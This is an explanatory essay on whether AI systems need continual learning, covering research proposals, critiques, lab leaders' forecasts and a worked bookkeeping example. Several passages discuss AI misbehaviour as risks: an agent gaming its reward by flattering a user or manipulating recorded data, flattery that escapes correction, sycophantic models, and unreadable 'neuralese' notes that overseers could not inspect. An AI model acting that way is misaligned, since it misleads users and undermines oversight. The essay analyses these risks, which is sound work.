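In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik agree that deployed models learn essentially nothing, but they do not think learning from action is enough. They propose a System A, which learns by observation, and a System B, which learns by acting. Infants learn by observation when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language between six and twelve months, and by action when they learn to walk. In a language model, pretraining corresponds to System A and reinforcement learning to System B.

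Each system is meant to make up for the other's weaknesses. A learner that only observes cannot choose what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from correlations. Acting lets a learner test causes directly, but it often requires a huge number of attempts and a well-specified reward. A robot that had watched many videos of people opening doors could try only plausible ways of turning a handle and learn from its attempts which ones work.

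The more unusual part of the proposal is System M, a controller that monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and switches between kinds of learning. A toddler may make a similar switch, playing with a new toy for a while and then watching another child. In current AI, engineers make that kind of choice when they select the data and decide when to move a model from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

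System M would not itself learn during the agent's life. An outer process modelled on evolution would try many starting designs and favour those whose agents did best over a whole lifetime. Since each life gives only one data point, this would take millions of simulated lives, in realistic simulators that run faster than real time. Sutton's doubts about simulators apply here too. Dupoux and colleagues present a blueprint without experiments and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

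Sutton told Sequoia, with some hesitation, that no one in the field had yet built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Dupoux and colleagues also give a counterexample to this claim: MuZero, a DeepMind program that did this for Go and video games, and in which Silver played a central role. Javed's narrower version, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

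### Slow results and rewards that agents can game

Real-world feedback is often slow to arrive, and it is noisy. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even a drug designed with AI would need trials that can't be finished overnight. If the health agent's user sleeps better in August, the advice may have worked or he may have been on holiday. Silver and Sutton propose using world models, which let an agent predict the results of many plans before trying one. This reduces the number of real attempts, but the predictions are only as good as the experience they are based on, and an agent has little of that when it starts a new job.

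Slow feedback is a bigger problem for an agent that learns everything from scratch than for one that starts with human knowledge from pretraining, such as the fact that coffee keeps people awake. It also affects some jobs much more than others. A programmer can run a test in seconds, while a head teacher may wait years to find out whether a new curriculum worked. Human head teachers still get better at the job despite this delay.

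An agent may also find ways to raise its reward without doing what the user wanted. The health agent could learn that praising the user raises his satisfaction scores more than exercise does, or that his recorded sleep looks better if he takes his watch off on bad nights. Steven Byrnes, whose comparison of AGI with immigrants Patel quoted, argues that the paper's proposals for rewards do not solve the problem of aligning such agents with human wishes.

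Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct the reward as they go. If an agent began to pursue a narrow target at everyone's expense, signs of human concern would change the reward before the harm became too great, much as employers revise a target once staff learn to game it. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. The reply is convincing for the late walks, where the harm was gradual and the user noticed it, but much less so where he cannot tell that anything is wrong. Because the outer level adjusts the reward to keep him satisfied, an agent that flatters or misleads him may never be corrected. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

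Building the reward into the agent does not remove the problem. Dupoux and colleagues note that animals' internal signals, such as the urge to explore or play, usually serve them well but can also lead to addiction or self-harm. They expect artificial agents with similar signals to have similar weaknesses.

### Whether the new era has already begun

Silver and Sutton wrote that the transition may have started with language models. Besides AlphaProof, they cited DeepSeek's work on teaching a model to reason through reinforcement learning, and prototype agents that operate a computer through the same interface a person uses. By the paper's criteria, this work has made real progress on two of the four changes, since agents now act on software and automatic tests give them grounded rewards. There has been less progress towards a continuous stream of experience, since the weights of most deployed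 models are still frozen.

Javed accepts Cursor's Tab as continual learning but, like Patel, wants a model that can learn something specific to one user. He says Cursor pools its users' data in large batches because updating a whole model on a single example damages what it has already learned.

If laboratories can move from batches to single streams by improving their current methods, Silver and Sutton's prediction could come true without the new foundations that Sutton now wants, and continual learning might cause little delay. If the damage persists, laboratories may have to train new models from scratch and accept worse performance for a while. Javed thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to do that. But a large laboratory can develop a small experimental model while it keeps selling its main one, so its commitment to its products would hold it back only if the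 new methods showed no advantage until someone had paid to run them at full scale.

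## The case that existing methods will be enough, or will automate AI research first

Nathan Lambert doubts that AI labs need new learning methods to keep making progress. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's first essay, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is already on. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts clever people from more useful work. Transformer quotes him as saying that scaling will deliver the equivalent of human learning "for free". He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than a better LLM.

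Mowshowitz instead argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at roughly their 2025 level and never learned on the job, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. For example, a firm whose model cannot learn each supplier's habits could make every supplier fill in the same invoice form. That is plausible for invoices, but a form cannot capture what a video editor knows about her audience.

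Other people accept that AI will need to learn on the job but expect automated researchers to solve that problem.

### Fitting six months into a context window

Patel describes the strategy he thinks laboratories are pursuing, although he doubts it will work. They train models on millions of tasks that a program can check, across thousands of RL environments. They hope this teaches models the general skill of making progress on open-ended work for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with that skill could learn a job from the material in its context, without any change to its weights.

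Under this bet, very inefficient training is also acceptable, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model to use spreadsheets, because the model needs vastly more examples than a person does. Over five billion sessions, that comes to two cents each. People need far fewer examples, but every new accountant has to learn spreadsheets again. On this view, slow learning in training hardly matters as long as the model learns quickly within a session. Patel agrees that models have been getting better at learning within a session.

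The cost of training a model in a skill can be spread only if many customers need that skill. A laboratory that needs a model to recognise cells on its own slides would have to pay for all the training itself, so the model would have to learn the skill in context instead. Patel notes that new employees often take six months or more to become worth their pay. The case for existing methods therefore depends on whether a model can hold six months of work in its context and use it well.

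Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how many tokens an agent would need to keep a record of its work in context. If an agent records its screen twice a second and each image takes 250 tokens, a one-million-token window lasts about half an hour. Ten billion tokens would hold eight months of non-stop recording. Recording eight hours a day for 125 workdays, or roughly six months, would take 1.8 billion tokens.

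Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI assumes that an office worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, at about the speed of speech, and rounds the total up to 100,000. At that rate, six months of work comes to 12.5 million tokens. The screen recording is almost 150 times as long, and nobody knows how much of the extra data a model would need to learn the job.

When the longest context windows held around a million tokens, Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows would be long enough to hold even the full screen recording in a little over two years. But in January 2026, Transformer still described companies as having raced to reach one to two million tokens, so the windows on sale had not kept up with the trend.

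The memory required is one likely reason. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the temporary store a model builds from its context soon takes up more memory than the weights. They work for Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Patel's figure for Llama 3 was 320 kilobytes per token, and the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the store becomes larger than the weights at about 440,000 tokens. For one worker, six months of text would need four terabytes, and six months of screen recording would need 576 terabytes.

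Newer designs use less memory per token, and four terabytes might be worth paying for if the worker is a senior lawyer, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying for 576 terabytes. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it cost too much to run. Even if six months fits in memory, the stored context keeps growing. O'Neill and Partridge conclude, as Patel does, that a model that keeps learning must move what it learns into its weights.

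A long context window is also of little use if the model loses track of its task. Amodei told Patel that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. Epoch AI reports that models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes went badly off course well before their context windows were full.

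### Whether better notes would do

If the full record is too expensive, the model has to choose what to keep and may choose badly, as Claude Code did with Patel's optimisation. Epoch AI grants that text summaries lose a lot of tacit knowledge, but thinks a longer window would make this less damaging because the model would not have to compress as much. It also suggests having models review recent work when idle and connect it with what they already have. In Patel's case, a model doing this might find that it had spent hours on the optimisation in one session and removed it in the next, and write down why it should stay.

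*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes". Its author is fairly confident of this but describes the proposed training loop as an untested sketch.

A model's notes do not have to be in words. Epoch AI mentions that a model could store experience as a learned version of its temporary store, which can hold more detail than a written summary. Greenblatt thinks better continual learning may well come from building on in-context learning, perhaps with "neuralese", internal messages not in any human language. He warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. People could not read neuralese notes and delete the bad ones, as they can with notes in English.

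Compression cannot recover information the model never received. Epoch AI notes that firms would have to digitise far more of their work and share it with the model, and new employees learn a good deal from phone calls and remarks in the corridor. Missing information would equally limit a model that updated its weights, so it is a reason to expect slow progress in some jobs but not to prefer one method over the other.

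### Whether a frozen model can imitate learning

Steven Byrnes thinks that proposals for longer contexts and better notes address the wrong problem, because they help a model keep track of information rather than build new knowledge. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) defends the narrow claim that a network that has learned to imitate a learner does not thereby become one.

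His examples of real continual learning are programs such as AlphaZero, which have one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing their weights. They can start from random weights and keep improving for as long as they run. Suppose one of these programs, a deep Q-network, learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. Developers then train a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the program's next move at every point in a record of the whole process. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it play the game.

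To keep improving as the Q-network did, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed, using only its activations, the temporary values it computes from its current input. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could do this by searching through every possible program until it found the Q-network's own learning algorithm, since that is what produced the record. But this search would need unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only among things a transformer can compute, and ends up with whichever comes closest to reproducing the record.

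Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps and let the weights change. A developer who does that doesn't need a model that imitates the algorithm. Byrnes thinks the same holds for imitating people. In his view, an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not how Joe changed during the month, at least not well enough to continue that learning for years in a field missing from its training data.

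He often illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. An explanation of eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who does not understand matrices, and the frozen model would have to rebuild its understanding from the basics for every token it wrote. A student with the same books would find them easier after a few weeks because her brain had changed.

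The dispute in the comments on Byrnes's article was largely about how much a frozen model can work out before it writes the next token. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and later layers cannot send their results back to earlier ones. One commenter argued that a transformer can therefore carry out at most about one step of weight adjustment per layer in a single pass. By that estimate, a model with 100 layers could carry out around 100 steps, while the Q-network took millions. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of steps.

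Another commenter replied that reasoning models make many passes. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would give it a chain of a million layers, but only the token passes from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries about 17 bits. The commenter thought reinforcement learning could still teach a model to write explanations that it could quickly put to use, and to try another when one failed. The commenter expected this to be messy and inefficient, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

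A third commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample. In it, a network trained on the learning history of another program, the teacher, appeared to learn with its weights frozen. Byrnes suspected that this history included the teacher's later, better play. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then using the same strategy to win in five minutes. A better test would cut the history off while the teacher was still improving and see whether the network overtook it. The commenter agreed that the paper's main graph did not show the network doing this, but still thought, with less confidence, that the results on unfamiliar tasks might.

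Byrnes's argument is persuasive about inventing new fields, but it applies much less to ordinary jobs. He acknowledges that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do eight-hour programming tasks just by recombining what they already knew. An AI editor learning what suits one podcast would mostly be recombining familiar ideas too. Byrnes's argument supports Patel more where many unfamiliar details depend on one another, as in a large private codebase with its own conventions, because Byrnes thinks models are more likely to fail there.

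The argument also does not apply to methods that change the weights. One commenter cited Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to produce LoRA weights almost instantly, so that an LLM can absorb new material without a separate fine-tuning run. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning because he doubts that it can build new ways of thinking, but it may be enough for an employer who wants a model to remember how the firm does its accounts.

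### Automating research before solving learning

In the discussion of linear algebra, the commenter who defended reasoning models also offered a premise for the argument that AI research will be automated first. They thought AI might not need to learn anything so deep to automate AI research, because statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and many easy improvements remain that need little beyond them.

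Greenblatt drew a similar conclusion a year earlier in a comment on Patel's essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it learned on the job as well as the best people do. Developers could make up for slow learning by building many RL environments, by spending heavily on computing where feedback is scarce, and by teaching a skill once and deploying many copies.

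He also gave a reason to expect human-level learning to come very late. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and Greenblatt expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with a similar amount of computing, it would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He concluded that AI would either learn less from each example than people do or need more computing per example. An AI could fall well short of human learning efficiency and still be a very good researcher.

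Daniel Kokotajlo, who replied to Patel on behalf of *AI 2027*, describes a chain of events in which AI becomes better than any human programmer, which speeds up the search for new algorithms. That leads to full automation of AI research, which speeds up the search again, so an advance that seemed years away arrives within months. He expects the advance to come in stages rather than as a single breakthrough. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model every week and later every day, using a growing share of data from real work. A more elegant method replaces this makeshift one within the year.

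Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it very implausible that an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child would find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century. He doubts that running a million copies would make up for that weakness.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because people often build machines that can do things their builders cannot. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, could not play Go at its level. An automated researcher would need to propose learning algorithms, write the code and interpret the tests, and none of these tasks obviously requires it to learn like a child. A laboratory could also keep the results of every experiment in a database that all copies of the researcher can search.

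Patel's argument is stronger if we think of research as a job. Human researchers gradually learn from failed projects which ideas deserve a month of work. Epoch AI gives research intuition as an example of something models would need continual learning to acquire, and notes that it can take months to find out whether a direction was any good. If this kind of judgement is what limits research, then automating AI research would require the continual learning that automated researchers are supposed to develop.

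He also argues that the laboratories do not act as if they expect to automate research soon, because they pay to train models on skills an AI researcher does not need, such as making a consultant's slides. But laboratories have to sell something while they work on automated research, and customers will pay for these skills, so the spending does not show what the laboratories expect.

### How much AI research AI was doing by September 2026

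Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. However, the estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed that it now had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

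Both companies were reporting on their own products. For an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written that work rejected both results. The team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please on questions they have studied themselves.

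This is good evidence for the first half of the ordering argument. Within a few months, frozen models took over much of the engineering in AI research without learning on the job as people do. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. OpenAI's staff still choose what to work on, and in the two outside cases competent engineering did not lead to research that the authors would accept. Experience probably matters most in choosing a question and recognising a weak result.

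The acceleration so far may also be modest. If Anthropic's 26% is a share of researchers' time, Claude does its part instantly and everything else takes as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Under the same assumptions, AI would have to take over 75% of the work to fit four years of progress into one. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for computers.

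Waiting for experimental results may especially slow research on continual learning. Noam Brown, an AI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says that experiments take longer as models work for longer, and that researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. He calls this perhaps the strongest case for long timelines. A million automated researchers could test a million learning algorithms at once, given enough computing power. But they would have to wait six months to find out whether an agent is still improving after six months in a real office, unless they had an accurate simulation of the office that ran faster than real time.

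## What AI leaders have said about the gap, 2024 to 2026

Leaders of AI labs see experiments that outsiders do not, so their views on continual learning are worth knowing, though they also have products to sell and money to raise. In December 2024, Google researchers published Titans, a design in which one part of a model keeps learning after release. Over the next two years, several leaders publicly discussed how much this kind of learning mattered and when it might arrive.

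Most of the statements in the table come from interviews with Patel. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke to CMSWire. He also explained the term on DeepMind's podcast, which *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* summarises. The remarks by Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, appear in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. A dash in the table marks a point the statement did not cover.

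| Who and when | What they mean by it | Is it necessary? | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher, May 2025 | Improving from a user's feedback, through notes, weight updates or both | Desirable, but notes might be enough | To begin within one or two years |
| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI, October 2025 | Remembering what a user tells the agent | Yes, for useful agents, along with other advances | Useful agents in about ten years |
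| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft, November 2025 | One model learning from all the data its users produce | It would settle the market if one model dominated | — |
| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, November 2025 | Learning each job after release | Yes, as it is for people | 5 to 20 years |
| Sholto Douglas, December 2025 | — | — | "Solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2026 | Learning at every moment, instead of every few months in a new training run | Probably, for AGI | After one or two big breakthroughs |
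| Jerry Tworek, early 2026 | Updating beliefs and knowledge after a failure | Yes, for AGI | — |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, February 2026 | A single model learning on the job | Perhaps not | A "good chance" within one or two years |
| Yann LeCun, with Dupoux and Malik, 2026 | Learning by observation and action after release | Yes, for autonomous learners | Probably decades, for learners of broad scope |

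### Breakthrough or engineering problem

Hassabis thinks that existing techniques can still improve a lot, but that AGI may also need one or two big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory, or longer or more efficient context windows. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings (transcribed by Versolexis), he said that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas, but that continual learning was one of the big things still missing.

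He uses the term loosely and sometimes says "long-term memory" instead. If a laboratory found a cheap way to keep a year of work in a context window, that would seem to count as one of his breakthroughs, even though the model's weights never changed. Amodei told Patel that longer contexts were an engineering problem that Anthropic was working on. So the two men may expect much the same advance and disagree partly about what to call it.

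AI leaders disagree more clearly about what AI can do without continual learning. Transformer reported that in August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026 he was also arguing that AI might not need it. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model broad skills, and in-context learning adapts them to the task. He thought that together these "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as an office worker. He was more confident that existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue.

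Amodei's confidence comes partly from watching early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from pages across the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to begin generalising too, as developers extend it beyond maths contests and code to many other tasks.

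He compared in-context learning to a slightly weaker and shorter version of what people do at work, and said a million tokens could hold days of human learning. By Epoch AI's estimate of an office worker's daily tokens, a million tokens covers two working weeks. That is enough for many projects but well short of the six months Patel has in mind.

Patel asked when an AI could acquire the skill his video editors have after six months. Amodei replied that it would look up past interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of edits and ask Patel and his staff questions. This would give the AI a good start, probably better than most new editors get. But Amodei was describing thorough preparation, while Patel had asked about improvement through practice.

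Amodei guessed there was about an even chance that the "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive within ten. He expected it to be able to do the editor's job. He thinks existing methods may produce it without continual learning, so a delay in continual learning would not necessarily change his forecast.

Anthropic sells models with frozen weights, so Amodei has a financial interest in saying that they are nearly enough. Fortune reported in October 2026, as the company prepared to go public, that its seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion. But Amodei's spending is more cautious than his forecast. He told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt, so he was buying much less. He attributed this caution to uncertainty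 about how quickly customers would adopt AI, but an investor who doubted that frozen models could do whole jobs would be just as cautious.

### A student and a list of faults

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" had misled the field. He said people began to use "AGI" because earlier programs were so narrow. A chess program could beat the world champion but do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to make models better at everything at once, which encouraged the idea of a finished mind that could already do every job. Sutskever said a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning for the rest.

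He therefore imagines superintelligence as a very able 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to start. One copy would learn programming and another medicine, and releasing the system would involve some trial and error. The copy learning medicine would not be a doctor on its first day in a hospital, so the economic effects would come some time after release, depending on how quickly the copies learned.

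Patel suggested that copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned, and that the combined model could then do every job in the economy, even if no copy improved its own learning algorithm. Sutskever thought this could well bring a period of very rapid growth but would not say how rapid, because an efficient worker would still have to deal with a large world where many things move slowly.

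Nobody knows how to build such a learner. Sutskever expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thinks the answer depends on why people generalise so much more reliably than models. His description usefully defines the goal, but it gives little reason to expect such a learner in five years rather than twenty. His doubt about current methods also suits his company, since a small laboratory can hope to overtake much richer ones only if their methods stop producing progress.

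Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had considered building superintelligence without selling anything first. By November 2025 he put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because even researchers find it hard to imagine very powerful systems until they see them. He said this might change the company's plans. The shift fits his view of learning, since a system that has to learn its jobs in the world must be released before it has learned them.

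Karpathy expects less from any single advance. Patel titled their October 2025 interview "AGI is still a decade away", but the decade referred more directly to agents that could work like an employee or an intern. Karpathy thought current agents lacked continual learning, were not intelligent enough, handled images and other non-text input poorly, and could not use a computer well. He called these problems tractable but difficult.

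According to Transformer, Karpathy also thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. This is compatible with agents taking a decade, because an agent that remembered every correction could still be bad at using a computer, and a promising paper may take years to become a dependable product.

Some of the other faults have been shrinking faster than a ten-year estimate implies. Amodei, who also saw computer use as an obstacle to deployment, recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Coding agents have since taken on much of the engineering at Anthropic. Ten years now looks too long for useful agents in software, but the estimate is harder to judge for jobs that leave fewer written records.

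### What each company stands to gain

A model that learned on the job would greatly benefit the company that sold it, which could charge more because customers would find it harder to switch. Patel notes in his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything. If the model had spent months learning how a firm works, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement.

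Leaders of AI labs have reason to say that continual learning is coming soon, but less reason to call it essential, because that would make their current products look inadequate. Amodei says that current models may be enough and that continual learning will probably arrive soon anyway, which is the most convenient position for a lab. He may still be right, and the progress of coding agents supports his first claim.

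Hassabis's view is less convenient for Google, which also sells frozen models. Big Technology describes him as quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons. But Google DeepMind is a large research organisation, and a need for new breakthroughs is a good reason to fund one.

Nadella has a different interest, because Microsoft does well if customers can choose among many models and keep their data with Microsoft. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth* reproduces his remarks to Patel that model companies might suffer a "winner's curse", in which they do all the work and a rival is one copy away from making the model a commodity. He said whoever holds the customer's data can then take a capable open model and train it further. He conceded that the contest would be over if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, but he thought no model had such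 a lead. The concession is more credible than his view that no model has such a lead, because it goes against Microsoft's interest.

Tworek worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. He now says that a model has no good way to update what it knows when it fails, and that he would not call a system AGI until it could work through difficulties and get unstuck. He left OpenAI to work on the problem, which shows that he takes it seriously but also gives him a professional stake in its being important and unsolved. The same applies to Sutton and Oak Lab.

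### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Douglas made the firmest prediction of the group. In May 2025 he told Patel that learning on the job would start to happen over the next year or two. Seven months later he went much further, saying on the No Priors podcast that he expected a satisfying solution by the end of 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

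Douglas left "satisfying" undefined, but the earlier interview gives some idea of what he meant. He did not know whether saved notes would be enough for a sufficiently intelligent model or its weights would also have to change. No user could tell a model "not like that" and have a server train it on the correction.

Douglas said this would be difficult to build, partly because users' behaviour is easy to misread. When Claude gets some code 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants. A system that counted this as a rejection would learn the wrong lesson. A thumbs up can also mislead, and he gave the example of OpenAI's trouble with sycophantic models, which flatter their users.

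*Prosaic Continual Learning* found in 2026 that newer models used their written notes more successfully, though not all of them did. It also tested two models by putting a note about an apple in their context. Claude ignored the note when it was irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. By November, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all had always-on assistants. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes updates that put Meta's Muse on smartwatches and let one of OpenAI's "dots" work on several of a user's computers. Such assistants gather plenty of experience to learn from, but these updates changed where they could work rather than how they learned.

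Models still improved mainly through new versions. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December. Companies trying to fill the gap described it much as Patel had in 2025. Noeri, a laboratory founded by Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford, stated at its launch in November that today's models "are frozen once training is done". On 2 December Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that businesses still had to guide their models repeatedly, like new employees. Noeri and Devotion sell a remedy, so they benefit from saying that the problem persists, but a large laboratory that had solved it would have good reason to announce it.

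Some products did change weights, including Cursor's Tab and Engram's models for teams. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer, but customers have to initiate this and supply the data. Noeri's system analyses a company's work and proposes changes, mostly to instructions, tools and the choice of model, but also to the weights when that is worthwhile. A person has to approve each change. Devotion does not change the large model. It adds a smaller one that learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach the large model.

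Research had gone further than the products. In Titans, the core model stays frozen while a small memory module updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, divides a network into fast layers that adjust immediately and slow ones that preserve older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method was enough for continual learning.

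In November 2026, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described another approach, which LeCun helped develop. A robot's world model adjusts while the robot is planning if, for example, an object is lighter than expected. This is close to the simulator Javed wants, which an agent corrects for itself, but it was a research result, not a product.

If Douglas meant that a leading model would learn from a user's corrections by changing its weights, his prediction had not come true by early December 2026. He has a better case if good notes count, because he had always said they might be enough. Even then, "solved" is too strong, because businesses still had to explain the same things to their models repeatedly. Anthropic or another laboratory may have had an unreleased method that worked. Patel, who follows the laboratories closely, was still writing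 in August about what would change "once we have continual learning".

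## The separate abilities that "continual learning" covers

Douglas's prediction was hard to judge because "continual learning" can mean several things, and a laboratory may deliver some of them years before others. Before ChatGPT was released, Kudithipudi, Pandit and colleagues (2022) had already described lifelong learning as a set of capabilities that artificial systems would need.

Suppose a building contractor starts using an AI bookkeeper in January. It knows accounting well but nothing about this firm. The owner wants it to improve as much by the end of June as a human bookkeeper would. That requires at least seven abilities. For each ability, the table gives a test that a system could pass while failing the others.

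| Ability | What it is | A test at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts across sessions | Recalling later what it learned in an earlier session | Told in January when the van insurance renews, it gives the date in June |
| Adapting to one firm or person | Working the way a particular customer wants | It charges fuel to the building job here and to overheads at another firm, as each prefers |
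| Gaining a skill by practice | Becoming able, through repeated attempts, to do something new | After 5,000 scored attempts, it can reconcile accounts in several currencies |
| Judging its own work | Telling good work from bad without help | It picks out its own wrong entries before anyone checks them |
| Learning from few examples | Gaining a lot from each example or attempt | After two corrections it gets a third, different case right, even if it forgets the lesson overnight |
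| Keeping old abilities | Learning new things without getting worse at others | After an update on new payroll rules, it does January's work as well as before |
| Pooling what copies learn | Passing one copy's lessons on to the rest | Once one firm corrects a mistake, copies at other firms stop making it |

### What notes and fine-tuning could supply

Customers in the building trade often hold back part of each bill, called a retention, until the builder has fixed any defects. In January a customer pays £9,500 of a £10,000 invoice, and the bookkeeper sends a reminder for the other £500. The owner explains the mistake and the bookkeeper writes a note. The note should be enough, as long as the bookkeeper reads it when a customer underpays and does not use it to excuse customers who are just late. The apple test in *Prosaic Continual Learning* showed that some models store a note correctly but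 then apply it in the wrong places.

By February the owner is tired of correcting which accounts the bookkeeper puts costs in. The firm has hundreds of small habits like this, most of them unwritten, but the provider could fine-tune the bookkeeper on three years of past entries. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasting at LessWrong, expects the first products sold as continual learning to train small LoRA-like additions to the model, perhaps a hundredth of its size or less, so that providers can still process many customers' requests together on the same weights.

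In April the bookkeeper has to learn new payroll rules. If it relies on notes, its weights stay the same and its old abilities are fairly safe. Fine-tuning could damage those abilities, though people disagree about how serious this problem is for large models. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced it. Developers put language models through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the last. He says the same about loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new things. But Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one to seven billion weights, so size alone doesn't guarantee that a model will forget less. They also report that models tend to forget less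 when they train on their own attempts than on examples from elsewhere.

Pooling is easy when the lesson is general and fits in a note. For example, the provider can send the rule about retentions to every copy that works for a builder. Pooling is harder when the lesson is in the weights. Engineers can merge separately trained weights, but one firm's habits would then affect another's accounts.

### Greenblatt's two deficits

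At the end of each month the bookkeeper must also estimate how complete each building job is, because this determines how much income the firm records. The foremen supply percentages, some optimistic, and nobody knows how accurate they were until the final costs come in months later.

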